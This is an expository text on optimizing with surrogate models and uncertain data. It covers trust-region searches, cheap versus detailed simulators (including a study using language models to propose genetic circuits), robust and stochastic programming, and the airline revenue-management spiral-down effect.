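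Suppose the wing search starts at x = 0, where the simulation gives a drag of 100 and a slope of −10. The surrogate is then 100 − 10x. With a distance of 4, the optimizer picks x = 4 and predicts a gain of 40, but the drag rises by 24. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is −0.6, so the search stays at x = 0 and the distance falls to 2. The optimizer now picks x = 2 and predicts a gain of 20, and the actual gain is 12. The ratio is 0.6, so the search moves to x = 2 and keeps the same distance. If the distance had been 1, the predicted gain would have been 10 and the actual gain 9, so the distance would have doubled.

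When the surrogate has the right slope at the current design, a small enough step gives a ratio of actual to predicted improvement close to 1. The search can therefore keep improving the design until the slope is zero or it reaches a design limit. It may still stop at a design that is better only than nearby designs. A surrogate fitted to scattered data may also have the wrong slope.

*Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (Liang, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test when designing circuit boards. A generative model produces a layout for a desired electrical response, and a surrogate trained on about 1.26 million simulated boards guides changes to it. Following the surrogate alone reduced the error in the full simulation by only 1.5 percent. The new method uses the surrogate to choose a direction for moving and resizing the board's metal rectangles, then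 tests a trial step in the full simulator. If the step helps enough, the method tries other step sizes in the same direction. Otherwise, it reverses direction or tries random changes, depending on the version. The new method reduced the error by 18 to 21 percent.

They also compared versions that differed in where the changes came from and how the method chose among them:

| Source of the changes | Surrogate chooses | Full simulator chooses |
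|---|---|---|
| Random | Error rises 1.3% | Error falls 12.5% |
| Surrogate's direction | Error falls 10.8% | Error falls 19.1% |

The version in the bottom right corner switched to random changes when the trial step failed. The surrogate's suggestions were clearly useful, but using the full simulator to make the final choice gave better results. The simulator also scored the unchanged layout each time, so the method could reject all the changes if none helped.

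### Penalties for uncertainty

An engineer who can run few or no simulations may prefer to avoid uncertain designs. The optimizer can then minimize μ + kσ, where k sets the penalty for uncertainty. With k = 1, design A scores 87 and design B scores 99, so the optimizer chooses A, whereas expected improvement favored B.

Song and colleagues penalize inductor designs that break manufacturing limits or get a low probability from a second model. They then run a full simulation of the chosen design and search again if it fails.

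These penalties need a measure of uncertainty that is large where the surrogate is wrong. One option is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. Xue and colleagues tested this with ten networks, along with a measure based on physics that takes less computation. At their metal surfaces, the transmitted wave must equal the incoming wave plus the reflected one. If the incoming wave is 1 and a network predicts −0.2 for the reflected wave and 0.5 for the transmitted one, at least one prediction is wrong, because 1 − 0.2 is 0.8, not 0.5. The size of this mismatch tracked the network's errors about as well as disagreement among the ten networks did, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. Xue and colleagues used both measures to direct the search toward uncertain patterns, as expected improvement does, but an optimizer could also use them as penalties.

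Engineers can also require new designs to resemble ones that already work. Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, design the laser pulses that compress fuel pellets in fusion experiments. When they used a surrogate to search directly over 12 numbers describing the pulse, they often got pulses unlike the surrogate's training data, for which its predictions were unreliable.

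Another experiment started from 60 pulses that already performed well and used a generative model to propose variations. Each new pulse had to have a predicted energy yield at least 10 percent higher than the original's, use no more laser energy, and have a similar mix of frequencies. In the full simulator, the new pulses raised the yield by an average of 17.7 percent, and 86 percent of them beat the 10 percent target. A second generative model, tested in the same way, raised the yield by an average of only 2.8 percent. Searching a surrogate can find real improvements, but staying close to known designs doesn't guarantee them.

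### The cost of trusting a cheap simulator

A simplified simulator can serve the same purpose as a fitted surrogate. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured how much this costs when designing small genetic circuits. There were few enough designs, 21,362, to score all of them with a cheap simulator and compare its choices with those of more detailed ones. Flynn defines the normalized loss as

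```
(best detailed score − detailed score of the chosen design) / (best − worst detailed score)
```

where the chosen design is the one that scores highest in the cheap simulator. A loss of 0 means that it is also the best design in the detailed simulator, and a loss of 1 means that it is the worst.

The average loss was 0.369 over 72 cases, which differed in the available parts, the type of circuit and the measure of quality. The loss was at least 0.5 in 25 cases and zero in only six. Picking a valid design at random would lose about 0.54 on average, so using the fast simulator still helped. With one set of parts, the average loss was 0.113 on one measure of quality and 0.801 on another.

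These figures reflect both inaccuracy and the loss from optimizing the wrong objective, because the detailed simulators often score a different property from the faster one. The detailed simulators are also models, and nobody built the complete circuits to check them. Flynn counted each set of parts only once, in a fixed order. When Flynn recalculated eight cases for every order, the loss rose in some and fell in others, by an average of 0.27, but never fell to zero.

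Flynn then tried several remedies, including fitting a model of the difference between the two simulators and using it to correct the faster simulator's scores. For one measure of quality, the model explained between 52 and 97 percent of the variation in this difference on randomly held-out designs, but a median of 21 percent on the designs that optimizers chose. For one set of parts, correcting the scores of high-scoring designs made the errors larger. For another measure of quality, the median on the designs that optimizers chose was 74 percent.

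Penalizing uncertainty rarely helped. Flynn ran many versions of the fast simulator with slightly different parameters and chose designs that scored well even in the less favorable versions. Of 608 such choices, 61 reduced the loss, 137 increased it and 410 left it unchanged. All the versions left out the same things, so the spread in their scores had almost no relation to the actual loss, with a median rank correlation of 0.09.

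Re-scoring worked much better. It used 34 percent of the computing budget to run the detailed simulator on the fast simulator's highest-scoring designs, then chose the best of those. On average, this came within 0.016 of the best achievable result, compared with 0.305 for the fast simulator alone and 0.034 for the detailed one alone. Re-scoring beat the fast simulator in 330 of 360 comparisons. Against the detailed simulator, it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its better average came from avoiding large shortfalls. Flynn chose the 34 percent share using the same data, so it might work less well on new problems.

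Using only the detailed simulator can fail because the computing budget allows too few evaluations. In one test, a detailed evaluation took as much computing time as 67 evaluations with a faster simulator, so the budget allowed only about 32 detailed ones. The search hardly got beyond its starting point and did worse than one that used the faster simulator.

### Language models as optimizers

Flynn also used two Anthropic language models from late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to propose the circuits. A third model's results were unusable because most of its answers were cut off. Flynn did not train any of the models further.

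When Flynn showed the models the surrogate simulator's score and asked them to improve their design, the average loss rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. A method that evolved a population of designs using the same feedback also increased the loss, from 0.61 to 0.71. When the models instead produced several designs without feedback and Flynn kept the one with the highest surrogate score, the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for Haiku and stayed at about 0.88 for Opus as the number of designs increased.

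Opus, the more capable model, found the fast simulator's best design in 86 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for Haiku. Opus's loss was 0.053 higher than Haiku's (95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105). This fits the idea that a better optimizer does more damage when its objective is wrong, but the difference is small and the interval almost reaches zero.

As a control, Flynn tested whether more optimization was harmful in itself by taking one set of proposals, selecting designs by their scores in the fast simulator as before, and judging them on two measures of quality. On one measure, the fast simulator's best design was a poor choice, and the loss rose from 0.56 to 0.67 as the search continued. On the other, the fast simulator's best design was also the best in the detailed simulator, and the loss fell from 0.31 to 0.20.

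## Planning for data that may be wrong

A company planning next month's production can't test its plan against actual demand beforehand, the way an engineer can check a surrogate's best design in a slower simulator. But it can specify in the model which numbers may be wrong. Robust optimization looks for a solution that satisfies the constraints for every value of the data within a stated set. Stochastic programming looks for one that performs well on average over a probability distribution of the data.

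### The robust form of a constraint

*Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (Soyster, 1973) let each activity's use of resources be anything within a given set, and counted a plan as feasible only if the resources suffice in every case. Researchers ignored this idea for more than two decades, according to *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012). *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) then showed that for several common types of problem, the robust version is still practical to solve, at least approximately, if the set of possible data is an ellipsoid.

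Take a single constraint, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, and suppose the true value of each coefficient can differ from its estimate aⱼ by up to dⱼ. Every combination of true values gives a different constraint, and there are infinitely many combinations. But a plan that satisfies the worst one satisfies them all. Since each coefficient varies separately, the left side is largest when every term is. If xⱼ is positive, the worst coefficient is aⱼ + dⱼ, and if xⱼ is negative, it is aⱼ − dⱼ. Either way, the error adds dⱼ|xⱼ|, so the robust constraint is

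```
a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ  +  d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ|  ≤  b
```

To keep the problem linear, the modeler replaces each |xⱼ| with a new variable uⱼ and requires that −uⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ.

Suppose the printer factory's tray machine sometimes runs slowly. A color printer may need up to 10 percent more than its usual slot of machine time, and a black-and-white one up to 20 percent more. The plan can include a fraction of a printer, since the machine can finish it the next day. The robust constraint is 1.1C + 1.2B ≤ 35. Color printers still earn far more per slot, so the company makes 20 of them and reserves 22 slots for them. The other 13 slots are enough for 13/1.2 ≈ 10.83 black-and-white printers. Profit falls from $5,050 to about $4,758.

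In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed an uncertainty budget, which limits how many coefficients can take their worst values at once. With a budget of one, either type of printer may be slow, but not both:

```
1.1C + B  ≤  35
C + 1.2B  ≤  35
```

The company can now make 12.5 black-and-white printers, for a profit of $4,875. If both types turn out to be slow, the plan needs 37 slots, two more than the machine has.

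An ellipsoid also rules out the case in which every error is at its worst. The sum of the terms dⱼ|xⱼ| then becomes

```
Ω × √(d₁²x₁² + … + dₙ²xₙ²)
```

where Ω sets the amount of protection. With Ω equal to 1, the four plans compare like this:

| Protection | Color | Black-and-white | Profit | Slots needed if both types are slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | $5,050 | 40 |
| One type slow | 20 | 12.5 | $4,875 | 37 |
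| Ellipsoid | 20 | 11.9 | $4,832 | 36.3 |
| Both types slow | 20 | 10.8 | $4,758 | 35 |

Budgets and ellipsoids save much more when a constraint has many uncertain coefficients. Suppose a machine makes 100 products that take an hour each, and each time can be off by up to 0.1 hours either way. Protecting against the worst case for every product requires a reserve of 10 extra hours. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, their total has a standard deviation of 0.58 hours, so a reserve of 3 hours would fail less than once in a million times. But if one cause, such as a worn part, slows every product together, the machine could need all 10.

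In an ordinary linear program, the modeler can write s for the unused slots and replace C + B ≤ 35 with C + B + s = 35. In a robust formulation, if the same plan, including s, has to satisfy this equation at every machine speed, the only solution is to make no printers. Nemirovski therefore advises modelers to keep uncertain limits as inequalities.

### What protection costs

The ordinary solutions to the 90 NETLIB problems were sometimes very fragile, but according to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey, protecting them against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. Protecting against larger errors can worsen it more, as in the printer factory, where full protection reduces profit by 5.8 percent.

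The survey also describes an antenna made of 40 rings. The optimizer chose how strongly to drive each ring to minimize the signal sent in unwanted directions. On a scale where the wanted signal is about 1, the ordinary design's unwanted signal was 0.018, but it rose to between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated trials where the settings were off by at most 0.1 percent. The unwanted signal was 0.110 for a design protected by intervals and 0.065 for one protected by an ellipsoid, and neither exceeded 0.12 even with errors of up to 2 percent. These figures are several times higher than the ordinary design's 0.018, which is unattainable in practice.

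Protection can also barely reduce performance. For a truss (a frame of thin bars) designed to carry one main load, the robust version deformed only 0.2 percent more under that load than the ordinary version. Under the worst mixture of the main load and small stray forces, the ordinary truss deformed more than 3,000 times as much as the robust one.

### Decisions that can wait

The basic robust method requires the company to fix every decision before it learns the data. Suppose two warehouses may each need up to 100 printers, but never more than 100 between them. To cover whatever each warehouse needs, a robust plan puts 100 printers in each. If the company can move printers after it sees the demand, 100 in total are enough. Nemirovski covers adjustable versions of robust optimization, which let some decisions depend on the data.

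Two-stage stochastic programming also separates the decisions that can wait from those that can't. Suppose the printer company is preparing for a trade fair where it will sell either 10 or 20 color printers, with equal probability, for $300 each. Building a printer beforehand costs $100, and building one overnight during the fair costs $180. Unsold printers are worthless. Write x for the number built beforehand, and y and s for the numbers built overnight and sold, with a subscript of 1 for low demand and 2 for high demand:

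```
maximize    −100x + ½(300s₁ − 180y₁) + ½(300s₂ − 180y₂)
subject to  s₁ ≤ 10,   s₁ ≤ x + y₁
            s₂ ≤ 20,   s₂ ≤ x + y₂
```

with no negative quantities. There is only one x, because the company has to choose it before it knows the demand. An eleventh printer built beforehand costs $100 and has a 50 percent chance of saving $180, which is worth $90. The company should therefore build 10 beforehand and another 10 overnight if demand is high. This earns $2,000 or $3,200, for an average of $2,600.

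In 1966, Wets proved that once the later decisions are worked out, choosing the early ones is a convex problem, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best overall. But the number of scenarios grows quickly. Twenty products with three possible demand levels each give about 3.5 billion scenarios. The usual remedy is sample average approximation, explained in the course notes *Sample average approximation*. The modeler draws a random sample of scenarios, treats them as equally likely and solves the smaller problem.

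### Why a sampled optimum is too optimistic

Write F(x) for a plan's true average profit and S(x) for its average profit over the sampled scenarios. Let x* be the truly best plan and x̂ the one that scores best on the sample. Then:

```
S(x̂)  ≥  S(x*)                   x̂ has the highest sampled profit
average of S(x*)  =  F(x*)        x* does not depend on the sample
F(x*)  ≥  F(x̂)                   x* has the highest true profit
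```

The first two lines show that the sampled optimum S(x̂) is, on average, at least as high as the best achievable profit F(x*). The third shows that the chosen plan's true profit is no more than F(x*). This is the optimizer's curse again, caused here by luck in which scenarios were drawn instead of by errors in a study.

In the trade fair example, the best achievable average is $2,600. With one sampled scenario, the solver forecasts $2,000 or $4,000, an average of $3,000. The average forecast falls to $2,800 with two scenarios and about $2,738 with four. Love and Bayraksan (2011) note that the average forecast never becomes more optimistic as the sample grows. Leaving out each scenario in turn gives a set of smaller samples, and any plan's average profit over the full sample equals the mean of its average profits over the smaller ones. Since the solver can choose a different plan for each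 smaller sample, the average of its forecasts for them is at least as high as its forecast for the full sample.

Testing a plan on new scenarios shows how optimistic its forecast was. Suppose demand is 20 in both of the company's sampled scenarios, so the solver's best plan is to build 20 printers beforehand, with a forecast profit of $4,000. The modeler keeps this plan fixed and calculates its profit in many new scenarios. Because these scenarios weren't used to choose the plan, the average profit across them is an unbiased estimate of what the plan earns. That average will be close to $2,500, so the forecast was about $1,500 too high.

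Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) developed a test to estimate how much profit a plan loses compared with the best possible plan. The test solves the problem again on fresh scenarios and subtracts the old plan's profit on those scenarios from the new optimal profit. Because the new optimal profit is too high on average, the difference tends to overstate the loss, which makes the estimate cautious. For the plan to build 20 printers, the test with two fresh scenarios gives $1,000, $100 or $0, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. The average is $300, while the true loss is $100. Repeating the test gives a confidence limit for the loss.

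These tests can detect sampling errors but not a wrong probability distribution, because the fresh scenarios come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Guarding against a wrong distribution

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the plan with the best average result under the worst distribution in a set. The set usually contains every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the one estimated from data.

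Suppose demand was high at three of the last four trade fairs, so the company estimates a 75 percent chance of high demand, when the true chance is 50 percent. Let the radius be the largest error in this probability that the company wants to guard against:

| Radius | Lowest chance of high demand considered | Printers built beforehand | Guaranteed average profit | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
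| 0 | 75% | 20 | $3,250 | $2,500 |
| 0.10 | 65% | 20 | $2,950 | $2,500 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 10 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 10 | $2,000 | $2,600 |

The guarantee fails at a radius of 0.10 because the set does not include the true probability. When a set does include it, the plan's true average can't be lower than its worst average over the set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this argument to sets built from data. If the method produces sets that contain the true distribution at least 95 percent of the time, the plan's true average falls below the guaranteed figure at most 5 percent of the time. Out-of-sample disappointment, the lecture notes' term for the chance of a shortfall, is a probability, whereas Smith and Winkler's expected disappointment is an amount.

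Many methods measure the radius by Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) points out that the standard guarantees for these sets assume light tails, and that their precision improves slowly with more data when many quantities are uncertain. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the radius can take about 1,000 times as much data.

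Sets of distributions that only reweight past observations need much less data, and their guarantees allow heavier tails, but those guarantees are exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. These distributions also give no probability to outcomes that are not in the data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) argues that sets based on one popular distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, are typically not confidence sets for the true distribution.

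The guarantees also generally require past observations to be independent draws from the distribution that will hold in the future. A company's records from before a pandemic, for example, may not meet this requirement.

### How large to make the set

Recent experiments have reached different conclusions about whether a larger set is better, partly because they measure different things. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) tested solutions that were supposed to meet a requirement with 90 percent probability. On new data, they did so on average once the set's radius reached 0.3, and the paper recommends making the radius as large as possible, but its test doesn't penalize caution. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) measured average cost. As the radius grew, costs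 first fell below those of the ordinary sampled solution, then rose for several of the methods. Because the best radius depends on the unknown true distribution, modelers have to estimate the best radius from held-out data.

The benefit of planning for wrong data can be small. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) planned ground delays from predicted airport capacity, then tested the plans with capacity 10 percent lower than predicted. Distributionally robust optimization with a small ambiguity set moderately outperformed ordinary stochastic programming on most of the dates tested, but on two dates stochastic programming did slightly better than the robust method with any size of set.

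Several methods choose the radius from past mistakes. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) measures how far earlier forecasts missed and uses a high quantile of those distances. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries different radii and checks how often the guaranteed figure holds in test batches. If none reaches the target, it keeps doubling the largest one. At the largest radius in its purchasing example, the safe plan is to order enough for the highest possible demand. Ordinary theory lets the radius shrink toward zero as data accumulate, but a persistent model error does not shrink, so the radius may have to stay large.

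*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) considers predictions from machine learning, which are often accurate but come with no useful limit on their errors. A set large enough to be provably safe may then be too large to give a useful plan. The paper's method compares a plan's guarantee with the best guarantee available at every radius, and looks for a plan whose guarantee is never much worse, so the planner doesn't have to choose one radius. In the trade fair example, the guarantee can be $350 worse than the best one with 10 printers and $1,000 worse with 20, but it is never more than $280 worse with 12.

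Even a well-chosen set may do little for average performance. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, study excess cost, the gap between a plan's true average cost and that of the best possible plan. They prove that, under standard conditions, neither distributionally robust methods nor similar adjustments can reduce excess cost by a percentage that persists as data grows, unless they use correct additional information, such as a reliable figure for average demand from another source. They also cite earlier work showing that some distributionally robust methods give the best possible trade-off between excess cost and out-of-sample disappointment. With plenty of data, then, the main benefit is often a more trustworthy forecast, and the plan itself may hardly improve.

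### Overcaution, arbitrary sets and missing probabilities

Critics of robust optimization say that it sacrifices too much to prevent events that may never happen. Brown and Rosenthal recommend plans that work acceptably in many scenarios, but warn that searching for a worst-case plan can distort the results. When no plan can handle every scenario, they suggest meeting the requirements of as many as possible. Uncertainty budgets and adjustable decisions also reduce overcaution, and the NETLIB results show that protection against small errors can require very little sacrifice. Still, a company that can easily recover from a bad month has less reason to protect itself than an engineer designing a bridge.

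The choice of set can also seem arbitrary. A modeler could assume that a color printer will need at most 10 percent more machine time, or at most 15 percent. Nemirovski agrees that theory alone can't settle this modeling question, but argues that people can usually state a plausible range more easily than a whole probability distribution. Engineers do something similar when they calculate the thickness a bar needs and multiply it by 1.2 or 1.5. A company that makes the same kind of forecast every week can base the range on its past errors, as with the priors used for shrinkage.

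Stochastic programming faces the opposite objection, that its probabilities may be unavailable or even meaningless. Nemirovski doubts that they make much sense for a decision that nobody can repeat. Brown and Rosenthal say that military planners prepare for what is possible rather than what is likely, so they seldom attach probabilities to their scenarios. Nemirovski accepts, however, that probabilities can be reliable in areas such as communications and mass production, where ignoring them may lead to needlessly cautious plans. Bertsimas (2011) adds that robust optimization can be useful even when the probabilities are known, because the robust problem may be easier to solve. A modeler can then choose the size of the uncertainty set to give a desired probability of protection.

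### Effects that nobody described

Nemirovski assumes that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie within the chosen set. The modeler can enlarge the set to allow for a wrong number, but not for a missing constraint, which has no number to vary.

Suppose the modeler has never heard of the tray machine but knows that either team may produce 10 percent less than planned. The robust plan is to make 18 color printers and 27 black-and-white ones, for $5,490 a day, but the machine still can't handle 45 printers. Allowing for a 30 percent shortfall would happen to bring the total down to 35, but that plan would earn only $4,270, compared with $5,050 for the correct plan. A stochastic program would have the same problem, because its scenarios would describe the teams' output and not the machine. Flynn's varied simulators also failed to protect the genetic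 circuits because they all left out the same things.

The factory would discover the tray machine's limit on the first day, but it might not notice a side effect that doesn't interfere with production. Suppose making color printers releases a solvent into a nearby stream, and neither the objective nor any constraint includes it. All four plans for the slow tray machine, from no protection to full protection, make 20 color printers a day, so they all release the same amount of solvent.

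## The spiral-down effect in airline revenue management

Robust optimization and stochastic programming usually assume that the decision doesn't affect the uncertain data. Demand at the trade fair was 10 or 20 printers however many the company built. Airlines can't safely assume this. The number of cheap seats on a flight affects how many people buy expensive ones, and the airline then uses those sales to decide how many cheap seats to offer on the next flight. If its model leaves out this connection, revenue can keep falling even though the airline updates its forecasts after every departure, which researchers call the spiral-down effect.

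### Littlewood's rule

Revenue management means controlling the prices and availability of things that lose their value on a certain date, such as seats on a flight. Suppose an airline sells tickets at two fares, and the customers who want the low fare book first. The airline chooses a protection level, the number of seats it reserves for customers who pay the higher fare. If it reserves too few, it turns away people who would have paid more, and if it reserves too many, the plane leaves with empty seats.

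Ken Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, published a rule for this choice in 1972. Write f₁ for the high fare, f₂ for the low fare and D for the number of people who want to buy at the high fare. If the airline protects ℓ seats, it sells the last of them only if D is at least ℓ. Protecting that seat is worthwhile as long as

```
f₁ × P(D ≥ ℓ)  >  f₂
```

The airline should therefore keep adding protected seats until this probability falls to f₂/f₁. That protection level is the 1 − f₂/f₁ quantile of high-fare demand.

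For example, suppose the fares are $400 and $100, and high-fare demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40. The thirtieth protected seat has a 27.5 percent chance of selling, so it is worth $110 on average, more than the $100 the airline could get for it now. The thirty-first is worth exactly $100, so the airline gains nothing by protecting it. The airline therefore protects 30 seats, and high-fare demand is 30 or less 75 percent of the time.

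Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, derive the rule assuming that demand for each fare does not depend on the other fare or on anything the airline does. Airlines used to make this roughly true by restricting cheap tickets in ways business travelers could not accept, such as requiring a minimum stay. Fiig, Isler and colleagues (2010), in *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, call the assumption "questionable yet tolerable" for fares with such restrictions. But after about 2000, competition from low-cost carriers led many airlines to drop the restrictions, and customers who would have paid the high fare could then buy the low one.

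### From 100 protected seats to none

Suppose an airline estimates high-fare demand from past high-fare sales. If it offers more cheap seats, some customers who would have paid the high fare buy those instead, and high-fare sales fall. The airline concludes that fewer people will pay the high fare, so it reserves fewer seats at that fare on the next flight and offers even more cheap ones. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) modeled this cycle mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

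An early version of the paper, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), contains an example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. Customers arrive in three groups, which average 50 people each. The first group will pay only the low fare, the second is flexible and will pay the high fare but prefers the low one, and the third buys only the high fare. The group sizes vary randomly from flight to flight.

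The airline's model has no flexible customers. It assumes that an average of 75 people want the low fare and 75 want the high fare. Littlewood's rule asks for the 0.3 quantile, which for a Poisson distribution with a mean of 75 is 70 seats. But about 100 people will pay the high fare if the cheap seats are gone, so the best protection level is 95. These are the average results at different levels:

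| Protection level | Low-fare tickets | High-fare tickets | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5.0 | 93.1 | 96.6 |
| 70 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 40 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 82.0 |
| 0 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 71.2 |

If the airline had kept the mistaken model's answer of 70, it would have lost less than 6 percent of its revenue. Instead, Kleywegt and colleagues had it start at 100 and adjust the level after every flight by stochastic approximation. In the standard form of this method, the airline raises the level by 0.3 of a small step if high-fare sales exceed it and lowers it by 0.7 of a step otherwise. The adjustments balance when high-fare sales are at or below the level on 30 percent of flights, as Littlewood's rule requires.

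But once the cheap seats have sold out, high-fare sales can't exceed the protection level, because only the protected seats are left. The level therefore falls after almost every flight. In all ten simulated runs, it fell from 100 to 0. At 0, revenue is hardly more than the 70 the airline would get from selling every seat at the low fare.

Fresh data made the plan worse because the airline used them only to update a number in its model. In the reformulation loop, a modeler who saw high-fare sales falling might ask why and add the flexible customers to the model. With the automatic update, the model still leaves them out, so the airline treats falling sales as falling demand. Checking the forecasts against later sales wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because when the protection level is near zero, the airline correctly predicts that it will sell very few high-fare tickets.

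### What the airline fails to see

The model in this example wrongly leaves out the flexible customers, and the sales data are censored, meaning they omit customers who wanted a ticket after the seats ran out. If the airline could count everyone who asked for the high fare, including those it turned away, the protection level would not spiral down. At a protection level of 95, the low-fare customers take the five cheap seats before any flexible customers arrive. About 100 people then ask for the high fare, and Littlewood's rule gives 95 again.

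Eren and Maglaras developed a forecasting method for censored sales. If the airline has 50 seats left for high-fare customers and sells all of them, the method records demand as at least 50 instead of exactly 50. They proved that with this method the protection level converges to the optimal level if high-fare demand does not depend on the airline's decisions.

When customers are flexible and arrive early, the protection level can collapse even if the airline counts every customer. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a thesis that works through the results of Cooper and colleagues, gives an example in which every flight has 60 seats and exactly 50 customers. All of them would pay $400, but they buy a $100 ticket if one is available. The airline starts by protecting all 60 seats and sells 50 tickets at $400 each, for $20,000 in total, which is the best it can do.

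It then applies Littlewood's rule to its sales record. The record shows a demand of 50, so it protects 50 seats and offers the other 10 for $100. The first 10 customers take those, and only 40 pay $400. With these fares, the rule picks the lowest level that covers demand on at least three quarters of past flights. After four flights the record is 50, 40, 40 and 40, so the level drops to 40:

| Flights | Protection level | High-fare tickets | Low-fare tickets | Revenue |
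|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | $17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | $14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | $11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | $8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | $5,000 |
| 1,025 onward | 0 | 0 | 50 | $5,000 |

Each stage from the third onward lasts four times as long as the one before, because the lower sales figure has to make up three quarters of a growing record.

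### When the level collapses and when it settles

The limit theorems assume that the distribution of recorded high-fare demand depends only on the current protection level, and that the forecasting method would find the right distribution if the data stopped changing. The collapse can therefore happen even when the statistics are sound. Whether it does depends on the number of customers, the ratio of the fares and the forecasting method.

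In Eijken's example, the protection level collapses because there are fewer customers than the 60 seats. With exactly 60 customers it would stay where it started, and with 70 it would rise. If the airline protected 50 seats, 10 of the 70 customers would buy the cheap tickets and the other 60 would ask for the high fare, so the airline would protect more seats next time. It would end up selling every seat for $400, although its model would be just as wrong.

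When demand is random, the ratio of the fares can decide the outcome. Suppose the airline assumes that high-fare demand is normal with a known standard deviation σ, and that the demand it records happens to average exactly the current protection level. After flight k, it can then expect the level to change by

```
σz / k
```

where z is the 1 − f₂/f₁ quantile of the standard normal distribution. If the low fare is 70 percent of the high fare, z is −0.52. With a standard deviation of 10, the level falls by an average of 5.2 seats after the first flight, 2.6 after the second and a total of about 27 after 100 flights. The falls get smaller, but their sum has no limit, so the level eventually reaches zero. If the low fare is less than half the high fare, z is positive and the level rises. At exactly half, it settles at a value that depends on chance.

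If the airline instead assumes an exponential distribution, the protection level collapses when the low fare is more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the high fare. For an airline that uses its raw sales record and always has fewer customers than seats, the protection level can never rise from one flight to the next, so it must converge, though not necessarily to zero.

The theorems describe what happens after infinitely many flights. In the simulation by Kleywegt and colleagues, the full collapse took around 2,000 flights, or almost 40 years for a flight that leaves every Monday. Other forecasting methods react faster. When Eijken simulated a mixture of customers with the same fares of 1 and 0.7, the airline started at the best level and lost about 7 percent of its revenue in fewer than five flights.

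### Evidence from real airlines

Kleywegt and colleagues say the spiral-down effect was already "known to some practitioners", but their evidence is theory and simulation. Some of the best evidence from a real airline comes from Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*. A large American airline gave them two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights, along with its demand forecasts and the code that allocates seats to fares.

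The airline's system, whose code had hardly changed in 25 years, has the kind of error that can cause a spiral. It treats each flight as a separate product, and both it and the forecasting models ignore the possibility that customers will switch to another flight, cabin or airline. Yet 91 percent of customers bought the cheapest fare available.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also found that the airline's analysts compensate for prices they consider too low by raising the demand forecasts before the system uses them. The higher forecasts make the system save more seats for later customers and charge more for the rest. On average, the adjusted forecasts exceeded actual bookings by 15 percent, with a gap of nearly 25 percent early in the booking period and 8 percent close to departure.

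According to the airline's own demand models, raising the lowest fare on its list would have increased revenue in 98 percent of cases. After the analysts' adjustments, the fares that customers saw were too low by this measure on 38 percent of flights. These percentages are only as reliable as the airline's models, which ignore switching.

This is good evidence that the airline used a wrong model and that people worked around it, but not that protection levels fell from flight to flight. The analysts' adjustments could have prevented a spiral. Similarly, in the inventory simulations in *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a company that forecasts demand from sales after running out of stock orders less and less, but the paper calls this unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast.

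Airlines also seem to have made money from the traditional systems. Fiig and colleagues cite a 1992 estimate that revenue management added 4 to 6 percent to revenue. But airlines have since removed most of the fare restrictions that separated different types of customers. *Managing Airfares Under Competition* (2023) reports a field experiment suggesting that more recent pricing policies lose revenue, in this case because they ignore differences in quality between competing airlines.

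### Models of what customers choose

The most direct repair is to model the flexible customers. *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 2001) starts with the probability that a customer will buy each ticket, given all the tickets on offer. In its example, an airline sells an unrestricted ticket for $800, one for $500 that customers must book 21 days ahead, and one for $450 that also requires a Saturday night stay.

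| Tickets on offer | Chance that a customer buys | Average revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 30% | $240 |
| $800 and $500 | 50% | $280 |
| $800 and $450 | 80% | $465 |
| All three | 100% | $505 |

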